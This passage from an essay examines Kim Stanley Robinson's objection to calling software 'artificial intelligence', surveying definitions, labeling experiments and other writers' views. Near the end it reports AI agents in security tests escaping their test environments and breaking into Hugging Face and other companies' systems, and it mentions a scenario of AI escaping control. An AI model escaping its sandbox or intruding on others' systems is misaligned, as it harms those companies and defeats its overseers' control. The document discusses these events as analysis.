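Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment, μ, could be a game, a maze or any other task that a computer could simulate and that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to get there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so it is larger for more complicated environments. The formula multiplies each expected reward by 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so that each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and adds up the results.

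Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one would score 0.1, while an agent that earned 0.4 and a perfect 1 would score only about 0.051. A high score therefore requires doing well above all in simple environments, and then in as many others as possible.

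The formula answers the charge that "intelligence" cannot mean anything definite. It also defines intelligence without referring to a mind, since it includes only rewards and the complexity of environments. A machine could get a high score without being conscious, and no one could tell from the score whether it was.

Robinson can reasonably reply that nobody uses the word this way when selling software. No company could calculate its product's exact score, because no general procedure can calculate K(μ). Experts also disagree on the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with and how much experience it needed. A program that performs superbly after practising on trillions of examples could do well by Legg and Hutter's standard and poorly by Chollet's.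 So "intelligence" can have a precise meaning, but a customer who hears the word can't tell which one applies, if any.

"Computation" is also too broad, and by Robinson's own standard that should count against "extremely rapid computation". The best reply is that a broad word does less harm if it suggests nothing false, and few people imagine that a computation has feelings. But a name that discourages people from imagining a mind could also mislead them by making them less likely to notice what the software can do. Someone who thinks of an agent as rapid computation, for example, may be too relaxed about giving it access to a bank account.

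### Experiments on the label

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the label given to software that makes decisions, or helps people make them, changes what people think of it. Their participants were English speakers recruited online, mostly in Britain. In the first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", and learned nothing else about the system. They rated how complex, controllable and familiar it seemed, among other things, and whether it had humanlike qualities such as intentions. They also judged whether it would be better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from recommending products to diagnosing mental illness.

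The second experiment had 622 participants and used six of the terms in short stories about a worker named Chris. In one story the system assigned him a machine component to check, and in the other it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Some participants read the same stories with a human manager in place of the system. Everyone then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it.

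The label made a difference in both experiments, affecting people's views of the system's properties, including its complexity, and their evaluations of it, including trust. Langer and colleagues warned that people could choose terms strategically to influence how others see a system, which comes close to Robinson's charge of public relations. While selecting terms for the second experiment, they used a language-processing program to measure how similar the ten terms were in meaning. It put "artificial intelligence" in one group with "robot" and "machine learning", and "computer program" in another with "algorithm" and "computer". That fits Robinson's suspicion that "artificial intelligence" brings robots to mind.

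The experiments were not very sensitive. They divided 397 people among ten terms, which left only about 40 people per term. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), so smaller effects could easily be missed. On the other hand, the first experiment gave the label every chance to matter, because participants had no other information, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day has a great deal.

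The effect may also depend on the listener. In the first experiment, people who were more enthusiastic about technology attributed fewer humanlike qualities to the systems but rated them as more competent.

None of Robinson's replacement names was among the ten terms. "Decision support system" is fairly close to "assisted data analysis", and "sophisticated statistical model" to "applied statistics", the name that the writer Ted Chiang prefers in an interview quoted by Grimmett. The stories about Chris also suggest that renaming AI would not help much if people kept the same verbs. Whatever the system's name, participants read that it "makes a decision autonomously without human intervention", and the verbs "assigns" and "evaluates" described it as doing a manager's job.

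In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues tested humanlike descriptions, not just the name. They showed 954 people descriptions of invented products, with or without humanlike language, and asked which products they would trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. The kind of product, combined with the kind of humanlike language, seemed to matter more. This counts against the idea that humanlike words simply make people trust software. But Robinson's claim is about whether people imagine a mind, and imagining one might make them trust the software less.

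## Tools, human responsibility and the response of others

Robinson regarded talking computers as tools long before he objected to the name "artificial intelligence". Dave Haeselin asked him about the future of AI in an interview for *Public Books*, when *Aurora* was his latest novel. In the extract that e-flux published, Robinson allowed that computers might one day talk well enough to pass the Turing test, but said they would "still be tools". He did not expect them to have a human kind of consciousness, or to be well placed "to act in the world". He predicted that there would be no singularity and that people would remain "the responsible parties when it comes to history".

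Robinson immediately hesitated over one of these claims. He remembered that Ship controls some of what happens on the vessel fairly well, and that it intervenes to stop a civil war. He said he had imagined Ship as a quantum computer, far quicker and more complex than anything people were likely to see in his lifetime. But Ship can intervene because it controls some of the vessel's equipment, and a much slower computer with the same connections could do some of the same things. Whether a computer is in a good position to act depends largely on what people connect it to, and developers now routinely connect language models to web browsers, email accounts and programming tools.

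The phrase "the responsible parties" could be a forecast that people will go on making the decisions that matter, or a moral claim that they must answer for the results even when software made the decision. The forecast could turn out to be wrong if people hand more and more of those decisions to software. The moral claim is much harder to refute, because handing over a decision is itself something people do. Robinson seems to have meant both, since he also said that humans "will still be deciding and making history".

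Robinson suggested to Haeselin that some people dislike being told that humanity has limits because they have stopped believing in a religious afterlife and may look for transcendence in travel to the stars or in uploading their minds to a computer. He called uploading a fantasy, or "just bad science fiction". The hope that a machine will solve every problem offers a similar escape, which Robinson had ruled out in his own novel by destroying Ship.

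Robinson reasons about institutions similarly. In early 2026 he told Matey that the annual UN climate conferences are a "cracked mirror" that shows countries their own dysfunction, and that it makes no sense to blame the mirror. He said the crucial work happens in national legislatures, central banks and energy industries. He had also called the Bing chatbot a mirror, and both comparisons shift attention from the thing itself to the people using it.

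### Drafting policy with AI

In 2024 Robinson gave a more concrete example to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which recorded the conversation for its first annual conference. The centre's *The future, accelerated* describes his example, in which citizens would use generative AI to help write policy proposals. Robinson called this "rapid-response governance". He also thought malignant actors could "pervert it from the top".

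The Centre compared the idea to Taiwan's digital consultations. In one of these, vTaiwan, participants vote on each other's short statements, and software groups people who voted similarly. This helps officials find statements that otherwise opposed groups support. A language model could then turn such a statement into a draft regulation, which few citizens know how to write.

A government could pervert this. Officials would probably choose the model, write the standing instructions it receives with every citizen's request, and decide which drafts to consider. A hidden instruction to avoid tax increases could skew thousands of proposals, and each citizen would see only one of them. The drafts could also become too similar without anyone cheating. Jiang and colleagues found that 25 language models mostly produced the same two metaphors about time, and a similar narrowing in policy drafts could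 be mistaken for public agreement.

The example supports Robinson's view that the outcome depends on who controls the technology. It also shows why "tool" is a slightly awkward word for the software. A citizen who cannot write a regulation will have trouble checking one, so the software would contribute some of the content, including choices the citizen never noticed.

### Other writers on the name

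There is no known published reply to Robinson's *Nature* interview, but other writers were making similar complaints, and some had started earlier. Six days before Robinson's interview appeared, the interviewer in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024) said that Chiang often argued in his recent *New Yorker* essays that popular culture frames AI in the wrong way.

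Chiang accepts that people need metaphors for new technologies, but objects when the metaphors mislead. He told TIME in 2023 that "hallucination" implies a mind capable of sensory experience. He preferred "confabulation", in which a person unknowingly fills a gap in their memory with something false. This term is more precise than Robinson's "mistakes", and it suits how models work, because the same calculation produces both real and invented citations. For that reason Chiang doubted that developers could stop the inventions and keep the facts. But "confabulation" is also a metaphor that compares the model to a person.

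Martha Wells comes closer to Robinson's charge that the name is public relations. Her Murderbot stories follow a partly human security robot that frees itself from its owner's control. In Scientific American's *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, an interview about the television adaptation, she said that people call ChatGPT artificial intelligence "as a marketing tool". She suspected that fictional artificial intelligence had helped convince the public that the real thing exists. She also said that corporations were taking advantage of people's tendency to anthropomorphise laptops, phones and anything else that responds to them.

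However, Wells does not object to the word "intelligence". She calls Murderbot a machine intelligence and thinks that somebody may build a real one many years from now. In effect, she wants to save the name for something that deserves it, while Robinson wants to replace it. Her standard, "sentient individual intelligence", is far stricter than that of the 1955 proposal, which considered only behaviour. Even a highly original mathematical proof could not meet it, because a proof is not evidence that its author feels anything.

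Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the term more directly in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) quotes their statement that "'AI' is a marketing term" and their advice to imagine scare quotes around it or replace it with something ridiculous, such as "mathy maths" or SALAMI ("Systemic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences"). The Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli had used the name SALAMI in 2019 to ask whether a SALAMI would develop emotions and whether a person could fall in love with one.

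The joke works because a sausage has no feelings, but it also makes true statements sound silly. "SALAMI found a linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees" is true, yet it sounds as absurd as "SALAMI will have emotions". Ridicule is therefore a poor way to judge which claims about AI to take seriously.

Bender and Hanna's serious alternative, "automation", is better. They argue that it describes much of what people call AI, and they don't think automation is always bad. An automatic blood-pressure monitor, for example, frees medical staff for more important work. The word prompts people to ask what job the machine is doing, who used to do it and who benefits from the change. Unlike Robinson's "assisted data analysis" and "cognitive prosthesis", it also doesn't imply that a person is in charge of every step.

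### Renaming AI to sell it

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was an early investor in OpenAI, proposed a new name for the opposite reason. In Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023), he argued that the technology amplifies what people can do, and called it "a steam engine for the mind". He had left OpenAI's board that February because of potential conflicts with his startup investing. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he used "amplification intelligence" in an argument for speeding up AI development. He said a medical assistant and a tutor on every smartphone would help billions of people, so each month of delay means more human suffering. Fortune covered his book about "superagency" in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (Goldman, 2025).

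"Amplification intelligence", like "cognitive prosthesis", presents the software as an extension of a person. Robinson argues that "artificial intelligence" is a public-relations name, but an investor also used a name much like one of Robinson's own for public relations.

Hoffman's customer service example shows that the term "amplification" can leave out job losses. He noted that if software makes each worker ten times as productive, companies will try to manage with a tenth of the staff. A call centre with 100 employees and a fixed number of calls would then need only ten, so the software would amplify the company while 90 people lost their jobs. Hoffman acknowledged this problem and suggested that companies could instead use the extra capacity to improve service, and that AI could help retrain those who lost their jobs.

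Even with the new name, Hoffman talked about the software as if it were a person. He called GPT-4 his co-author and said that it had a sense of humour. To explain why it invents references, he imagined it deciding that the user really wanted citations and that it had better make some up. When one of the hosts was pleased that he had said "wrong" instead of "hallucinations", Hoffman agreed, but he used "hallucination" a few minutes later. Hoffman is only one speaker, but he chose the new name himself and had good reason to remember what it meant.

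Robinson was a guest on Hoffman's podcast in December 2023. According to Possible's *Kim Stanley Robinson on narrative and civilization* (2023), he discussed how AI may change the way people organise themselves. He made his case against the name to *Nature* a year later. The podcast's producers used chatbots such as ChatGPT in the episodes and advertised AI as "another kind of guest".

### Acting without being conscious

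Many people with very different opinions of AI believe it is a tool. Salon (2026) asked in June whether people had forgotten that AI is "just a tool", and argued that, as with rockets and medicines, it matters who uses it and how. Chiang thinks comparing AI to a tool is often dishonest. In October he told Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that AI's promoters call it a tool like a hammer while insisting that it will be "transformative in a way that hammers are not".

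Chiang's objection is political. He finds it useful to think of AI, as the researcher Ali Alkhatib does, as an ideological project that shifts authority from individuals to centralised power structures. He can easily see how AI helps capital against labour, but finds it very hard to see how it could do the reverse. Robinson expresses a similar fear when he warns of perversion from the top. But he evidently thinks citizens could also use the technology to gain power, and his untested policy-drafting scheme is a possible answer to Chiang.

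A more serious difficulty for the tool view is that software can act on its own without being conscious. An agent runs on the same loop as a chatbot, except that when the model writes a command, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. It might write a command to list the files on a computer, receive the list, and then write a command to open one of them. After hundreds of rounds, it may have done something that nobody asked for or foresaw.

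In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR described the break-in in an August investigation. In October, Ed Finn wrote in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that models from Anthropic and Google had also escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Finn directs a centre at Arizona State University that Robinson has helped for years, but the column is not a reply to Robinson. Finn thinks that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder, and that this becomes a problem when "the beholder is your boss" and the software has automated your job.

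The obvious reply is that people built the agents, gave them their task and ran them on computers people owned. OpenAI must answer for what the agents did. American courts reached a similar conclusion about much simpler software. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines. A jury convicted him in 1990, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, ruling that prosecutors did not have to prove he had meant to cause damage.

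The reply works well for responsibility, even if AI isn't a tool, since owners are responsible for their dogs and dogs aren't tools either. But it is less useful for judging how dangerous the software is. People usually guard against a dangerous tool by keeping it away from anyone who would misuse it. That isn't enough with an agent, which can commit a break-in even when a well-meaning user gives it a harmless task. Someone who thinks of the agent as a tool, and so considers only the user, may neglect to limit what it can reach or to monitor what it does.

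The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. To maintain that control, they recommend monitoring, audits and ways of shutting a system down safely, much like the safeguards engineers use with other dangerous machinery. In a guide to the essay later that year, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. They then wrote a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that such systems should not control critical infrastructure. For Narayanan and Kapoor, calling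 AI a tool is partly advice about how to build and use it, whereas Robinson's version in *Public Books* was closer to a prediction.

### Capability, autonomy and consciousness

Robinson says that the name "artificial intelligence" makes people imagine a mind, but the word "mind" combines capability, autonomy and consciousness, which are separate questions. Capability is what a system can do, such as prove a theorem. Autonomy is how much it does without a person choosing or approving each step. Consciousness is whether it experiences anything.

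A system can have one of these without the others. A chess program can beat every human player, but it does nothing until somebody starts a game. Morris's program spread across the internet by itself and could do almost nothing else. A mouse presumably feels pain, though it can't follow a mathematical proof.

The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure capability by setting problems and checking the answers, and they can study autonomy by reading records of what an agent did and what its users told it to do. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and a language model's statement that it is conscious proves little, because its training data is full of people's descriptions of their experiences.

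Most of Robinson's firmest statements are about consciousness. He told Haeselin that talking computers would not be conscious in the way human brains are, said the Bing chatbot didn't want anything, and insisted in August 2026 that language models are not sentient. He may be right, and the mathematical results of that autumn do not show otherwise. His statements about capability are mostly forecasts, and they are less consistent. He has said that a computer might pass the Turing test or even write a novel, but also that artificial general intelligence will not arrive by 2030 and that the models were reaching their limits.

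Robinson has said least about autonomy, partly because he defines an agent as conscious. On Where Shall We Meet in 2025, he said that an AI agent would be "a consciousness that makes decisions of what it wants". This let him accept that people can use AI malevolently while denying that it has agency. By that definition, the programs that broke into Hugging Face were agents only if they were conscious. Software developers use the word without that condition, and a company has to do the same work to keep an agent out of its servers whether or not the agent is conscious.
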